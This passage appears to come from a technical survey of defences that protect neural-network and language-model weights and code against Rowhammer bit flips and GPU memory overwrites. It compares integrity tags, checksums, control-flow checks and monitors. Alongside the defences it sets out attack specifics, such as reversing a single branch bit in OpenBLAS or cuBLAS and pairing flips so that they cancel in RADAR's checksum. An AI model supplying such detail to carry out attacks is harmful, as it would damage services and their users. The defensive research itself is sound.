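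| Tag length | One corrupted block per second | One every 64 milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| 28 bits | 8.5 years | 199 days |
| 32 bits | 136 years | 8.7 years |
| 46 bits | 2.2 million years | 143,000 years |
| 56 bits | 2.3 billion years | 146 million years |
| 64 bits | 585 billion years | 37 billion years |

Both rates are high compared with those of published attacks on GPUs. On the RTX A5000, Lin and colleagues' GPUThor attack flipped about one bit per bank every 3.7 seconds. At that rate, if each flip hit a different block, a 28-bit tag would fail to detect a flip about once every 31 years on average.

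A 28-bit tag is weaker against an attacker with many targets. Someone who corrupts one block per second on each of 100 machines can expect to succeed about once a month. This attacker would first set off about 268 million alarms, and an operator who responded to even a few of them would end the attack, but a 64-bit tag protects the machines without relying on that response.

Repair attempts weaken a tag, because every candidate the controller tries is another chance of a false match. Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues calculate that a version of SafeGuard with a 32-bit tag would last about nine years at one corrupted block every 64 milliseconds, but only six months if each faulty block led to 18 checks. SafeGuard avoids most of these checks by first rebuilding the data of whichever chip failed last time. CSI:Rowhammer accepts tags that differ in up to three bits, so flips in the tag itself do not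 prevent a repair. This reduces the effective strength of its 56-bit tag to about 41 bits.

### SafeGuard, CSI:Rowhammer and PT-Guard

Storage was long the main obstacle to tagging all of memory. An 8-byte tag for every 64 bytes of data adds 12.5% to the memory needed, and fetching the tag from a separate region requires an extra memory access. In Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues' simulations, this arrangement slowed programs by 18.7% on average. Three research designs avoid most of this overhead by storing the tag in existing space.

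| Design | Place and length of the tag | Average slowdown | What it can repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGuard | ECC bits; 46 bits, or 32 with Chipkill | 0.7% | One flip per 64 bytes or one faulty data line; a whole chip with Chipkill |
| CSI:Rowhammer | ECC bits; 56 bits | 0.67% on DDR5, 0.74% on DDR4 | Up to 8 flips per 32 bytes; any number if a clean copy is on disk |
| PT-Guard | Unused bits in page tables; 96 bits | 1.3%, or 0.2% when optimised | 70% to 93% of faulty page-table entries |

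SafeGuard makes room for a cryptographic tag by correcting errors over 64 bytes at a time instead of 8. SECDED modules still protect every 8 bytes separately, with 8 check bits each, although modern processors read 64 bytes at a time. Repairing a single flipped bit across all 64 bytes takes only 10 of the 64 check bits. SafeGuard uses 8 more to recover from a faulty data line and the remaining 46 for the tag.

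The larger block makes SafeGuard worse at repairing scattered flips. If two bits flip in different 8-byte words, SECDED can repair both, but SafeGuard usually has to report an error. Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues show that this hardly matters for natural faults, which are rare. An attacker can cause far more flips, and if they land at random, blocks eight times as large will contain about eight times as many double flips.

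CSI:Rowhammer leaves difficult repairs to the operating system, which has more time and information than the memory controller. Eight parity bits narrow the search for the flipped bits. Finding five flips in a 32-byte block takes about 0.3 seconds, seven take up to 10 minutes, and eight take five to seven hours. Juffinger and colleagues call correcting eight flips practical, but that delay is too long for any service.

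For model weights, reloading from disk is usually a better option. The operating system can immediately replace a damaged page that is an unchanged copy of part of a file. This applies to weights if the program maps the model file directly into memory, because the model does not change them while it runs. The repair code must also be protected from bit flips, so Juffinger and colleagues keep it in 16 kilobytes of memory on the processor chip.

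*PT-Guard* (Saxena, Saileshwar and colleagues, 2023) protects only page tables, but it works without ECC memory, which most laptops and phones lack. Each page-table entry has 40 bits for the page number, enough for 4 petabytes of memory, but a machine with one terabyte needs only 28. The 12 spare bits in each of eight neighbouring entries provide room for a 96-bit tag. If the tag does not match when the processor looks up an address, the memory controller withholds the whole block of eight entries. It can then try likely corrections, since neighbouring entries often hold consecutive page numbers, and check each one against the tag.

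This method might also suit GPUs, whose page tables GPUBreach targeted. According to Lin and colleagues, an NVIDIA page-table entry has 46 bits for the page number, which leaves 18 spare on a machine with one terabyte of memory. But Saxena and colleagues tested PT-Guard only on simulated CPUs.

The slowdown figures for all three designs come from simulations of general CPU programs. Programs that frequently accessed main memory slowed the most, by about 4% in the worst cases. A large language model reads nearly all its weights from memory for each word it generates, so its slowdown could differ from the reported averages.

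### Intel SGX and TDX

None of these three designs appears to have reached a product, but Intel has sold processors with memory tags for years. Its Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect a small region of memory with 56-bit tags. Its Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) cover whole virtual machines and prevent the cloud operator's software from reading their memory. TDX uses 28-bit tags, according to Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues.

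Intel TDX also has a mode called logical integrity, which stores one ownership bit per block instead of a MAC. This mode stops other software from accessing the memory but does not detect a flipped data bit. A customer who wants protection from Rowhammer therefore needs to know which mode the cloud provider uses.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes TDX as detecting corruption, remapping and replay. The claim about replay is doubtful. Replay means restoring an old block together with its old tag, and because the two still match, a 28-bit tag alone cannot detect it. Fakhrzadehgan, Ramrakhyani and colleagues explain in *SecDDR* (2023) that replay protection requires either a tree of further checks, which is too slow for large memories, or an authenticated connection to the memory. Replay matters mainly when an attacker has physical access.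 To replay a block using Rowhammer, the attacker would have to flip many specific bits in both the data and the tag.

### What GPU confidential computing checks

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing for GPUs with its Hopper generation. It extends a protected virtual machine, such as one under TDX, to include the GPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025) examines the system on an H100. Data sent from the CPU to the GPU is encrypted and authenticated, and the customer can verify that the GPU is genuine. But the GPU has to work on unencrypted data, so weights and code are stored unencrypted in its memory.

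The authentication therefore protects weights in transit, but not from bit flips after they arrive. Access controls stop other software from reading or writing the protected memory, but Rowhammer changes bits without accessing them. Gu and colleagues give no indication that the H100 keeps a MAC for each block of its memory. The H100's ECC can still catch such flips, within its usual limits.

Sources disagree about whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their HBM. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the B100 does, although the researchers could not yet test this. *CloakLM* (2026) states that HBM on both Hopper and Blackwell is access-controlled but unencrypted, because encryption would slow every access too much. The Blackwell benchmarking paper claims that weights are protected in GPU memory, but lists encryption only for the links between chips. *CloakLM*'s account is more specific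 and seems more likely to be right. The answer matters less for Rowhammer, because encryption without an integrity tag would not detect a bit flip.

Confidential computing may still help by limiting who shares the GPU. In Gu and colleagues' setup, one virtual machine had the whole card, so no other customer could run a program on it. Confidential computing is not an option for the cards in the published GPU attacks, which belong to the older Ampere generation.

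### Tags for neural-network accelerators

A graphics card with GDDR6 has little room for SafeGuard's method. If it stores 2 bytes of check bits for every 32 bytes of data, as Lin and colleagues infer, the tag can have at most 16 bits. A corrupted block would pass the check once in 65,536 attempts. At GPUThor's rate on the A5000, about one error per bank would go undetected every three days. Pooling the check bits over 128 bytes would allow a 64-bit tag, but leave no room for repair information and force the card to fetch all 128 bytes for even a small read.

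Chips built only for neural networks have better options. Gu and colleagues cite confidential-computing designs for neural processing units (NPUs) and intelligence processing units (IPUs), and note that researchers can change this hardware more freely than they can change a commercial GPU.

An accelerator that reads weights in long, predictable runs can use larger blocks for integrity checks. For a model with 7 billion FP16 weights, which fill 14 gigabytes, an 8-byte tag for every 64 bytes would add 1.75 gigabytes, but one for every 4 kilobytes would add 27 megabytes. With the larger blocks, the chip would have to read a full 4 kilobytes before it could check any of it. That suits weights but is wasteful for page tables, where a program often needs a single entry.

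Replay protection can also be simpler for weights. A general-purpose processor has to track the latest version of every block, since any program may change any block at any time. Weights stay the same while the model runs, so one version number can cover them all. Intermediate results change, but in a predictable order, so the chip's software can calculate their version numbers instead of storing them.

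### Detected errors still cause stoppages

An integrity check can prevent a model from using corrupted weights, but an attacker who keeps flipping bits can still interrupt it. Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues accept this because silent corruption could let the attacker take over the machine, which is worse than a crash. They cite SGX-Bomb, a 2017 attack that used Rowhammer to lock up processors with SGX. Gu and colleagues note that confidential computing does not guarantee availability on either CPUs or GPUs.

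Operators can limit the stoppages by preventing more bit flips. Juffinger and colleagues recommend keeping targeted row refresh on alongside the tags, even though attackers can bypass it. Saxena and colleagues suggest that after an alarm, the operating system could move the affected data to another row or stop the program whose data is in the aggressor row.

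## Protecting the code that runs the model, including GPU programs

A model with intact weights can still give wrong answers if something changes the instructions that multiply and add them. On a CPU, these instructions are in a framework such as PyTorch, the mathematical libraries it calls, or a standalone program compiled from the model. On a GPU, most of them are in GPU programs that the driver copies into graphics memory.

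An attacker can change code in memory by flipping bits with Rowhammer or by exploiting a software bug to overwrite it. ECC and memory tags can catch some bit flips but not overwrites, because the memory controller computes new check bits or a new tag for whatever the software writes.

### One flip in a shared library

In *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) present FrameFlip, an attack that can do a lot of damage by flipping a single bit in OpenBLAS, a library of matrix routines that PyTorch, TensorFlow and other frameworks can use on CPUs. Programs on the same machine normally share one copy of such a library in memory, so one flip can affect every model that uses it.

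The flip reverses a conditional branch, an instruction that chooses between two paths through the code. On common processors, "jump if equal" and "jump if not equal" differ by a single bit. The altered instruction is still valid, so the program keeps running but takes the wrong path and computes a wrong result.

Li and colleagues used Rowhammer on a desktop computer with an Intel processor and DDR4 memory. They tested ten combinations of image classifier and dataset:

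| Dataset | Models | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | VGG-16, ResNet-34, ResNet-50 | 71.6% to 76.2% | 0% | 0.1% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | VGG-16, ResNet-34, ResNet-50 | 92.4% to 95.1% | 0.7% to 1.2% | 2.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16, ResNet-34, ResNet-50 | 92.5% to 93.6% | 9.5% to 10% | 10% |
| Fashion-MNIST | LeNet | 88.9% | 6.5% | 10% |

Some results are worse than random guessing because the routine goes wrong in the same way every time.

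FrameFlip does not depend on the model's weights, unlike the single flips in GPUHammer. Li and colleagues tried reversing each of 116 branches in the library's matrix multiplication routine, and at least nine of these reversals each lowered the accuracy of all ten models by more than 88% of its original value. An attacker therefore needs to know which library a service uses, but not which model.

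A defence that uses the same library as the model can fail along with it. DeepDyve, for example, runs a second, smaller model and repeats the calculation if the two disagree. In Li and colleagues' test, FrameFlip corrupted both models, and DeepDyve flagged nearly every prediction as faulty. These flags would alert an operator, but repeating the calculation with the same corrupted library could not produce the right answer.

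Restarting the model does not remove the fault either, because the operating system keeps the altered copy of the library in memory and reuses it for later programs. The fault lasts until the computer reboots.

Li and colleagues suggest placing the most critical instructions in a protected region such as Intel SGX, or having the compiler write them so that an attacker needs several bit flips to change the execution path. Either would protect only the selected instructions. FrameFlip works only on CPUs, and only if the program loads the library separately instead of including its own copy.

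### The same weakness in compiled models

Later studies found similar weaknesses in a GPU library and in compiled models. In 2026, GPUBreach ruined models running on GPUs by changing one branch in cuBLAS. *BITSHIELD* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) examined models that the TVM compiler had turned into standalone CPU programs. These programs contain their own matrix routines, so a bit flip in a shared mathematical library does not affect them, but their own code is just as fragile.

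Chen and colleagues compiled 13 image classifiers and flipped every bit of their code, one at a time. On average, 2.88% of the bits reduced the model to random guessing when flipped. About 80% of these harmful flips also made the model give the same answer to most inputs. In one example, a flip made a function return before it had finished.

Storing the weights as small whole numbers protects the code much less than it protects the weights. It reduced the number of code bits that cause harm when changed in two of three models, but left more than 11,000 in each. The experiment changed the bits directly, without Rowhammer, so it measured how fragile the code is but not how easily an attacker could reach those bits.

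A compiled ResNet50 for CIFAR-10 had only 43 kilobytes of code, in which 12,070 bits were harmful if flipped. Random flips are therefore much less likely to hit the code than the weights, and a defence can check all of the code often.

### Why GPU code is easier to overwrite

On most CPUs, the operating system lets a program either write to a page of memory or run it as code, but not both. This limits the harm from a buffer overflow, a bug that lets a program write past the end of an array. An attacker who exploits the bug cannot simply change existing code or run new code stored as data.

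Guo, Zhang and Yang (2024), in *GPU Memory Exploitation for Fun and Profit*, found that the driver for NVIDIA GPUs did not set the read-only bit in GPU page-table entries, even for pages that held code. The entries also have no bit to mark a page as non-executable, so the GPU would run data as code.

Park, Kwon and colleagues had already reported part of this finding in *Mind Control Attack* (2021), which described writable code pages on two GeForce cards from the Maxwell and Pascal generations. *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how that attack replaced some of a model's GPU programs with code that did nothing. The model then skipped part of its calculation, and its predictions became no better than guesses.

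Guo and colleagues ran injected code on a server GPU to change the weights of four image models. Altering 10% of the first-layer weights cut the accuracy of one, a vision transformer, from 93.64% to 0.09%. They injected the code through a buffer overflow they had added to the software themselves, because they found no usable one in the machine-learning frameworks. The experiment therefore shows only what an attacker could do if a framework had such a bug. However, an earlier study they cite found 13 overflows in a set of 175 common GPU programs.

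Randomising the addresses of code and data makes them harder for an attacker to find, but it had no effect on virtualised GPUs and never covered NVIDIA's driver library.

Guo and colleagues confirmed the weaknesses on Volta, Turing, Ampere and Ada GPUs, with drivers released between July 2021 and March 2024. NVIDIA acknowledged their report, but it is unclear whether later drivers began setting the read-only bit, or whether Hopper and Blackwell GPUs behave differently. The GPUBreach attack doesn't show whether later drivers set the bit on Ampere, because it took over a page table before changing cuBLAS, and an attacker with that much control could turn the bit off.

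### Read-only code pages

NVIDIA could make code pages read-only by changing the driver. Guo and colleagues set a page's read-only bit by hand while a GPU program was running, and the GPU then blocked every attempt to modify the page. The overhead should be small, since the GPU already reads the page table when it accesses memory. Preventing the GPU from running data as code is harder because it would require a new bit in the page-table entry and hardware to check it.

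Making pages read-only stops software from overwriting them but does not stop Rowhammer, which needs no write access to the pages it changes. Code pages on CPUs are normally read-only already, and the FrameFlip attack still changed one.

Read-only pages also do not prevent code reuse, in which an attacker chains together pieces of existing code to do something its author never intended. Guo and colleagues demonstrated a limited version of this attack on GPUs, using code from NVIDIA's driver library.

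### Signed and attested code

A signature lets a computer check that code is genuine before running it. The developer computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and signs it with a secret key. The loader recomputes the hash and starts the program only if it matches the signed one. With attestation, the hardware sends a remote customer a signed report of what it has loaded, which the customer can compare with the expected version.

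Both methods catch code that someone altered on disk or during delivery, but neither detects later changes, whether from Rowhammer or a software overwrite. A model server may run for weeks, so a check at startup leaves nearly all of that time uncovered. Attestation in GPU confidential computing has the same gap if it measures the code only at startup.

Hashing a library each time a program loads it could catch FrameFlip's changes, provided the loader hashes the copy in memory and not a fresh one from disk. Models that are already running would remain affected.

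Repeating the check while the model runs would narrow the gap, but bit flips can also corrupt the checking code. Chen and colleagues point out that a single flip can make a program skip the comparison.

### BitShield

BitShield, a defence by Chen and colleagues, adds two checks to a model during compilation, without retraining the model or changing its weights. The simpler check computes a checksum of all the code before every layer runs and stops the program if the checksum is wrong.

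The other check, the semantic integrity guard, looks for signs that the model reached its answer in an abnormal way. It first measures how far the model's output probabilities are from being equal for every category. It then calculates how much this distance would change if each weight in the last layer changed slightly, and adds up the sizes of these changes to get *g*.

Before the model goes into service, BitShield calculates *g* for all the training data and records the minimum, average and maximum. It later raises an alarm if *g* falls outside the range

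*min* − 0.3 × (*avg* − *min*) to *max* + 0.3 × (*max* − *avg*).

For example, if the training data gave a minimum of 2, an average of 5 and a maximum of 10, the accepted range would be 1.1 to 11.5.

An attacker could try to disable the guard by changing its code, so BitShield makes the guard's result depend on the checksum. It scrambles some of the numbers *W* that the guard needs with the correct checksum *c*₀, and unscrambles them with a checksum *c* that it computes from the code in memory. Both steps use XOR, an operation that flips a bit wherever the other number has a 1:

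(*W* ⊕ *c*₀) ⊕ *c* = *W* only if *c* = *c*₀.

If the code has changed, the guard computes with the wrong numbers, and *g* will probably fall outside the accepted range. The compiler also spreads the scrambling steps throughout the guard's code, so an attacker would need many precise bit flips to undo them.

Chen and colleagues tested BitShield on ten compiled image classifiers. They simulated the bit flips using rates the Blacksmith study measured on DDR4 modules. The simulated attackers knew the model and the defence in full, and an attack counted as successful if it reduced accuracy by at least 3% without causing an alarm or a crash. Without BitShield, 98.75% of attacks succeeded. With it, all 5,000 attacks on code failed, as did 92.52% of the 2,500 attacks on weights.

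Together, these results give the average "mitigation rate" of 97.51% that Chen and colleagues report. This differs from a detection rate because in 47% of the attacks on code, the attacker found no usable bits to flip. The checksum before each layer caught 25% of the attacks, the guard caught another 25%, and the remaining 3% did too little damage to count.

BitShield slowed the models by 2.47% on average. The largest slowdown was 8.22%, for a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, because a model with 1,000 categories has a large last layer. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of words and word fragments, so BitShield might slow it considerably more. Chen and colleagues checked two models for false alarms at the recommended setting, and BitShield raised none on ordinary test images.

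BitShield should also detect code overwritten by software, since changing any single bit alters the checksum, but it was tested only against bit flips and only on a CPU. Its checksum, Adler-32, is fast but uses no secret key, so an attacker who could freely choose several bits to flip might leave the checksum unchanged. BitShield would need changes to protect a model that runs in PyTorch and calls a shared library, which is the arrangement FrameFlip exploits.

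### WarpGuard

Some attacks leave the code intact but change the order in which the GPU runs it. Writable memory may hold a GPU program's return addresses, which mark where to continue after a function ends, and its tables of functions to call. A buffer overflow can change either one and make the GPU run instructions the attacker chooses.

*WARPGUARD* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents a defence that checks the destination of a function return, or of a jump through a table or pointer, immediately before the program goes there. It compares a return address with an authenticated record of where the program should continue. For a jump through a table or pointer, it allows only destinations listed for that particular instruction. If the check fails, the program stops.

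WarpGuard builds these rules from machine code because companies often supply GPU libraries without source code. The machine code also shows whether a risk exists. The compiler may keep a return address in a register, where an overflow cannot reach it, or remove the function call. In 86 of 125 classifications of compiled code, Santos-Grueiro found no jump that needed this kind of protection.

WarpGuard's main evaluation covered 77 compiled files for CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for GPU programs. WarpGuard classified 51,621 points in these files that direct program flow, including 1,343 function returns, and made 52.2 million checks while the programs ran. In representative attacks on return addresses and function pointers, the unprotected programs did what the attacker wanted, while WarpGuard stopped them before they jumped to the corrupted address. These attacks were selected cases, so the results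 do not give a general detection rate.

If the machine code does not reveal a jump's legitimate destinations, WarpGuard reports the jump as unprotected, and the operator can refuse to run the program. An attacker may still be able to swap one permitted destination for another on the same list.

The main version inserts its checks with NVBit, a tool that modifies GPU programs as they load. Santos-Grueiro compares the speed of this version and a lighter one on a narrower set of programs and a single GPU generation, so those timings do not measure the slowdown from protecting all 77 files. The slowdown will be greater for code that makes risky jumps often, and code with no such jumps needs no checks.

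WarpGuard can catch a wrong return address or function pointer at a protected jump, whether software or a Rowhammer flip caused the error. But it assumes that the code itself is unchanged, so it does not detect a flipped or overwritten instruction. If an attacker turns an addition into a subtraction, for example, the program still follows its normal path. A reversed branch like FrameFlip's would also go undetected, because both of the branch's destinations are legitimate.

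### ShadowScope

ShadowScope, by Almusaddar and colleagues, defends a GPU program by comparing it as it runs with a recording of its normal behaviour. It uses the GPU's performance counters, which track events such as executed instructions and memory reads. Attackers can use the same counters as a side channel, an indirect source of information about someone else's program.

A neural network runs many GPU programs in succession, and their timing varies. ShadowScope therefore places a small marker program before and after each one and compares each marked section separately with a reference recording. A section matches if the correlation is above 0.8. ShadowScope raises an alarm only after four mismatches in a row, to avoid false alarms from isolated noise.

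Almusaddar and colleagues tested 18 programs on a Tesla V100 and a GeForce RTX 4060, including four image classifiers. Each attack test used a subset of these programs, with 100 normal runs and 100 runs under attack for each:

| Attack | Programs tested | Attacks detected | False alarms in normal runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 7 | 96% | 9% |
| Mind Control Attack | 4 image classifiers | 95% | 2% |
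| Rowhammer | 7 | 100% | 4% |
| Deliberate slowdown of memory | 7 | 100% | 4% |

The false alarms are a serious problem for a busy service, because at a rate of 2%, a model that runs ten times a second would trigger one every five seconds on average. False alarms were most common in short programs, where the counters provided too few readings for a reliable comparison. One sorting program had them in 25% of its normal runs.

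ShadowScope got its perfect score for Rowhammer by detecting the unusual memory traffic of an attack rather than a flipped bit. This could give an operator time to stop the attacker, but ShadowScope would probably miss a flip that had already happened. A model with a wrong weight executes the same number of instructions as before, and so does one that subtracts where it should add. A flip or overwrite that makes the model skip a layer is much easier to detect.

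The counters limit where ShadowScope can be used. The monitoring software must run in the same application as the program it checks, and administrators often disable access to the counters because the readings can leak information between users. Collecting the readings also slows the program, though Almusaddar and colleagues do not say by how much for this version.

A further proposal, ShadowScope+, builds the counters and the comparison into the GPU. In simulation it slowed programs by 4.6% on average and 9.2% at worst, and added about 0.03% to the chip's area. The simulated GPU was based on the GTX 480, a card from 2010, so the slowdown and added area may differ on a modern accelerator. The tests covered buffer overflows and the Mind Control Attack, but not Rowhammer.

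## Checking the weights while the model runs

A monitor like ShadowScope would probably miss a wrong weight, but other research designs check the weights themselves. Weights normally stay the same while a model runs, so a program can compute a short signature from them in advance and compare it with one computed later. Some of these checks work on existing hardware, unlike memory tags such as SafeGuard's.

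Researchers built the early designs to stop the progressive bit-flip attack. This attack chooses the most damaging bits using the model's gradients, which show how much the error grows when a weight changes. *RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) reports that ten such flips cut the accuracy of an INT8 ResNet-18 on ImageNet from about 70% to 0.18%, while 100 random flips lowered a model's accuracy by less than 1%.

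### RADAR's group checksum

Li, Rakin and colleagues examined 1,000 bit flips that the attack chose in each of two INT8 image classifiers. All the flips in ResNet-20 and 913 in ResNet-18 hit the top bit of a weight. Their defence, RADAR, therefore uses a very small checksum that is most sensitive to that bit.

RADAR divides the weights of each layer into groups, adds up the weights in a group to get *M*, and keeps two bits:

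*S*_A = ⌊*M*/256⌋ mod 2 and *S*_B = ⌊*M*/128⌋ mod 2.

The brackets mean rounding down, and "mod 2" gives 0 for an even number and 1 for an odd one. Flipping the top bit of a weight changes the sum by 128, which always changes *S*_B. Take a group of four weights, 3, −20, 15 and 7:

| Weights with a flipped top bit | Group after the flips | Sum | *S*_A | *S*_B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, −20, 15, 7 | 5 | 0 | 0 | Correct |
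| 3 | −125, −20, 15, 7 | −123 | 1 | 1 | Detected |
| 3 and 7 | −125, −20, 15, −121 | −251 | 1 | 0 | Detected |
| 3 and −20 | −125, 108, 15, 7 | 5 | 0 | 0 | Missed |

In the last row, one flip lowers the sum by 128 and the other raises it by 128. An attacker who knows about the check could add a second flip to cancel the first. RADAR makes this harder by interleaving the groups, so that each contains weights that are far apart in the layer. The spacing is secret, so the attacker does not know which weights share a group.

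RADAR also masks the weights, using a secret 16-bit key for each layer to select which ones to subtract instead of add. If the key reverses the sign of one of two opposite flips, their effects add up to 256 and *S*_A changes. But the key can also make two flips in the same direction cancel. With a random key, any two top-bit flips in the same group have about a 50% chance of passing the check, and the attacker can no longer choose a pair that is certain to pass.

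The checksum is less likely to catch flips in lower bits. Flipping the second-highest bit changes the sum by 64, which changes the signature only if the sum crosses a multiple of 128. If all sums are equally likely, this happens half the time for the second-highest bit and once in 128 times for the lowest. Li, Rakin and colleagues found that an attacker who avoids the top bit needs about 30 flips instead of 10 to do similar damage to ResNet-20. They suggest adding a third signature bit to cover the second-highest bit.

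With groups of 512 weights, RADAR detected about 95% of bit flips in ResNet-18. The signatures needed 5.6 kilobytes, and the check slowed a simulated ARM processor by 1.83%. A conventional 13-bit checksum (CRC) would have needed 36.4 kilobytes and slowed the processor by about 10%.

Unlike these tests, real hammering also flips bits the attacker did not choose, as Roy and colleagues point out. They designed their backdoor attack to account for all of these flips. The extra flips give a checksum more chances to detect the attack, but most are below the top bit, and RADAR detects those flips less reliably.

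### Hashes and bait

Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021), in *HASHTAG*, use a stronger signature but apply it only to the layers where flips do the most damage. Their Pearson hash uses a table *T* that contains the numbers from 0 to 255 in random order. For each 8-bit weight *x* in turn, the program updates the hash *h*:

*h* ← *T*[*h* ⊕ *x*].

The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR. If one weight changes, *h* is wrong from that point on, because different numbers never lead to the same table entry. The hash therefore detects any change to a single weight, whichever bits flipped. If several weights change, the last of them could bring *h* back to its correct value, but only one of that weight's 256 possible values does so, so the chance of missing such a change is about 0.4% per layer. The program also reads the weights in a secret order, so an attacker cannot work out which value would pass.

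HASHTAG chooses which layers to hash by estimating how much the model's error would change if each weight changed sign, then ranking the layers by the average sensitivity of their five most sensitive weights. Hashing one to five layers was enough to detect all 50 attacks on each of six image classifiers, with no false alarms. The hashes and their tables took up at most 1.3 kilobytes. On a Jetson TX2, a small NVIDIA computer, hashing took up to 1.8 milliseconds, less than 1% of the time the GPU needed to classify an image.

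These results depend on an attacker who does not try to avoid the check. Javaheripi and Koushanfar assume that the attacker knows which layers the check covers, but they tested the standard attack, which does not use that knowledge. An attacker could target bits in other layers, but would need to flip more of them. Hashing every layer would prevent this, but the overhead grows with the amount of data hashed.

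In *NeuroPots*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2023) try to draw the attacker towards weights that they monitor. They add "honey neurons" whose weights look especially damaging to flip, and use a checksum to detect changes to those weights. When it detects a change, the system restores the weights from a clean copy in a protected part of the processor. *ObfusBFA* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2025) reports that NeuroPots adds 9.7% to the running time. A later version of *ObfusBFA* lists an accuracy loss of 1% and a mitigation rate of 93.3% for ResNet-20.

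Bait works only if the attacker searches for the most damaging bits. Abumandour and colleagues did not do this when they attacked biases and normalisation weights. Such high-precision values made up between 0.2% and 9.7% of the parameter bits in their six image and audio networks, so a check can and should cover all of them with little overhead. RADAR's signatures, however, are for 8-bit weights.

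The attack also kept working while the owner fine-tuned the deployed model. Any defence with fixed signatures has to compute new ones after each such update and verify that the weights are correct when it does so.

### Moving the weights

ObfusBFA changes the weights' positions in memory instead of checking them, so an attacker who knows the original layout targets the wrong bits. It adds dummy neurons, whose weights are all zero, or dummy layers, which pass their input on unchanged. Each addition moves the real weights stored after it to new addresses without changing the model's answers.

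Yan and colleagues first list the addresses of the sensitive weights, which are those with the largest gradients. They then generate random arrangements until they find one in which no sensitive weight occupies an address on that list. In language models, they add dummy neurons only to the feed-forward layers, which process each word separately. They leave out the attention layers, which combine information from different words, because changes there could interfere with the stored results that speed up text generation.

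ObfusBFA is one of the few defences of this kind tested on language models. Yan and colleagues tested it against BitHydra, an attack meant to make a language model more expensive to run. Without the defence, BitHydra succeeded at least 97% of the time on two Qwen1.5 models and Llama-2-7B, using 4 to 30 bit flips. ObfusBFA reduced its success rate to zero.

The defence protected image classifiers well, but less consistently. Thirty chosen bit flips reduced the accuracy of ResNet-20 from 85.4% to 11.5% without the defence, and to 82.5% with it. When the attacker also flipped bits around each known location, accuracy fell to 76.1% in the worst test on that model. One attack aimed at specific wrong answers still succeeded 22.9% of the time on a ResNet-34. ObfusBFA slowed ResNet-20 by 6.6%, but the overhead for a language model may differ.

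Yan and colleagues suggest generating a new arrangement periodically, for example every ten minutes, because Rowhammer can take hours. The interval may need to be shorter on GPUs, since GPUThor found a suitable flip in under a minute with ECC off. However, the attacker would also have to discover the current arrangement.

They exclude attacks that flip arbitrary bits in weights or biases. Moving a bias by a few positions does little to stop an attacker who can use a flip anywhere in the array. The dummy neurons might make the array harder to find, but neither these researchers nor Abumandour and colleagues tested the two defences together.

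ObfusBFA can also protect code on CPUs, by inserting instructions that do nothing except move the code around them. Yan and colleagues reversed each of 154,554 conditional branches in a compiled copy of OpenBLAS. Only 85 of these changes reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50, and 148 caused a crash or a timeout. Once the code has moved, an attack aimed at a known branch will therefore most likely have no effect.

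*HammerDodger* (2023) moves weights by shuffling a network's channels, the feature maps that each layer produces. Swapping two channels doesn't change the answer if the next layer's weights are swapped to match. HammerDodger also monitors the logits, the raw scores from which the model computes its answer, for signs of an attack. Yan and colleagues list its slowdown as 0.8%.

*DNN-Defender* (2023) moves the weights within the DRAM chip, swapping victim rows with other rows before their bits flip. It starts with the rows that hold the weights an attacker would most want to change. Earlier row-swapping defences move the aggressor rows instead. According to the paper's abstract, this method makes a targeted attack no more effective than random flips, without reducing accuracy on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

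*DNN-Defender* needs memory that can swap rows internally and a way to specify which rows hold important weights. The owner of an existing graphics card cannot add either. Shifting Rowhammer thresholds are also as much of a problem for this defence as for targeted row refresh.

### BARE-AI's activation counters

*BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) proposes counters inside an AI accelerator that summarise each layer's output as the model runs. The counters record, for example, how many values are close to zero and how common extreme values are. A classifier compares these statistics with records from clean runs and from runs under attack. Because the counters measure the effect of a bit flip, the method might also detect faulty code, but the tests covered only changed weights.

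BARE-AI detects large changes best. For 32-bit floating-point weights, it detected 95% to 98% of attacks on exponent bits but only 70% to 75% of those on fraction bits. Most fraction flips do little harm, so missing them matters less. It detected 91.3% of single random flips, with a false-alarm rate of 4.2%. On two image classifiers, it still detected at least 93.8% of attacks designed to keep the statistics close to normal.

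The results for language models were more mixed:

| Model | Flips | Accuracy before | Under attack | After repair | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100 | 67.3% | 22% | 27% | 82% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 100 | 67.8% | 15% | 28% | 84% |
| BERT-Large | 200 | 91% | 1.25% | 9% | 74% |

In a separate test on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, the detection rate was 90% for Llama-3.2-1B and 95% for Qwen3-0.6B, both in INT8. These models are small, so the results may not apply to the much larger ones that cloud services run.

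As with ShadowScope, false alarms could be a problem for a busy service. It would be better for an alarm to trigger an exact check of the weights than to stop the service immediately.

Rahaman and colleagues estimate that the monitor would add less than 4% to the accelerator's area, less than 3% to its energy use and about 10% to the time per inference. A lighter setting reduces the delay to about 6%. These estimates are for a tiny neural network that would run on the chip, but the detection rates come from a larger software classifier running on an RTX A6000. The chip version may therefore detect fewer attacks.

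### What a full check costs

A language model with 7 billion FP16 weights reads nearly all of its 14 gigabytes for every token, a word or part of a word, that it generates for a single user. An RTX A6000 can read 768 gigabytes per second, so this takes at least

14 ÷ 768 ≈ 0.018 seconds, or 18 milliseconds.

A separate check of all the weights would have to read them again. Doing this for every token would double the memory traffic and reduce the maximum speed from about 55 tokens per second to 27. Checking less often is much cheaper:

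| Full check | Share of each second spent checking | Tokens the model can generate between checks |
|---|---|---|
| After every token | 50% | 1 |
| Once a second | 1.8% | 54 |
| Once a minute | 0.03% | 3,300 |

The table includes only the time needed to read the weights. The Pearson hash takes longer because each step depends on the one before, so a GPU would have to divide the weights into many blocks and hash them in parallel.

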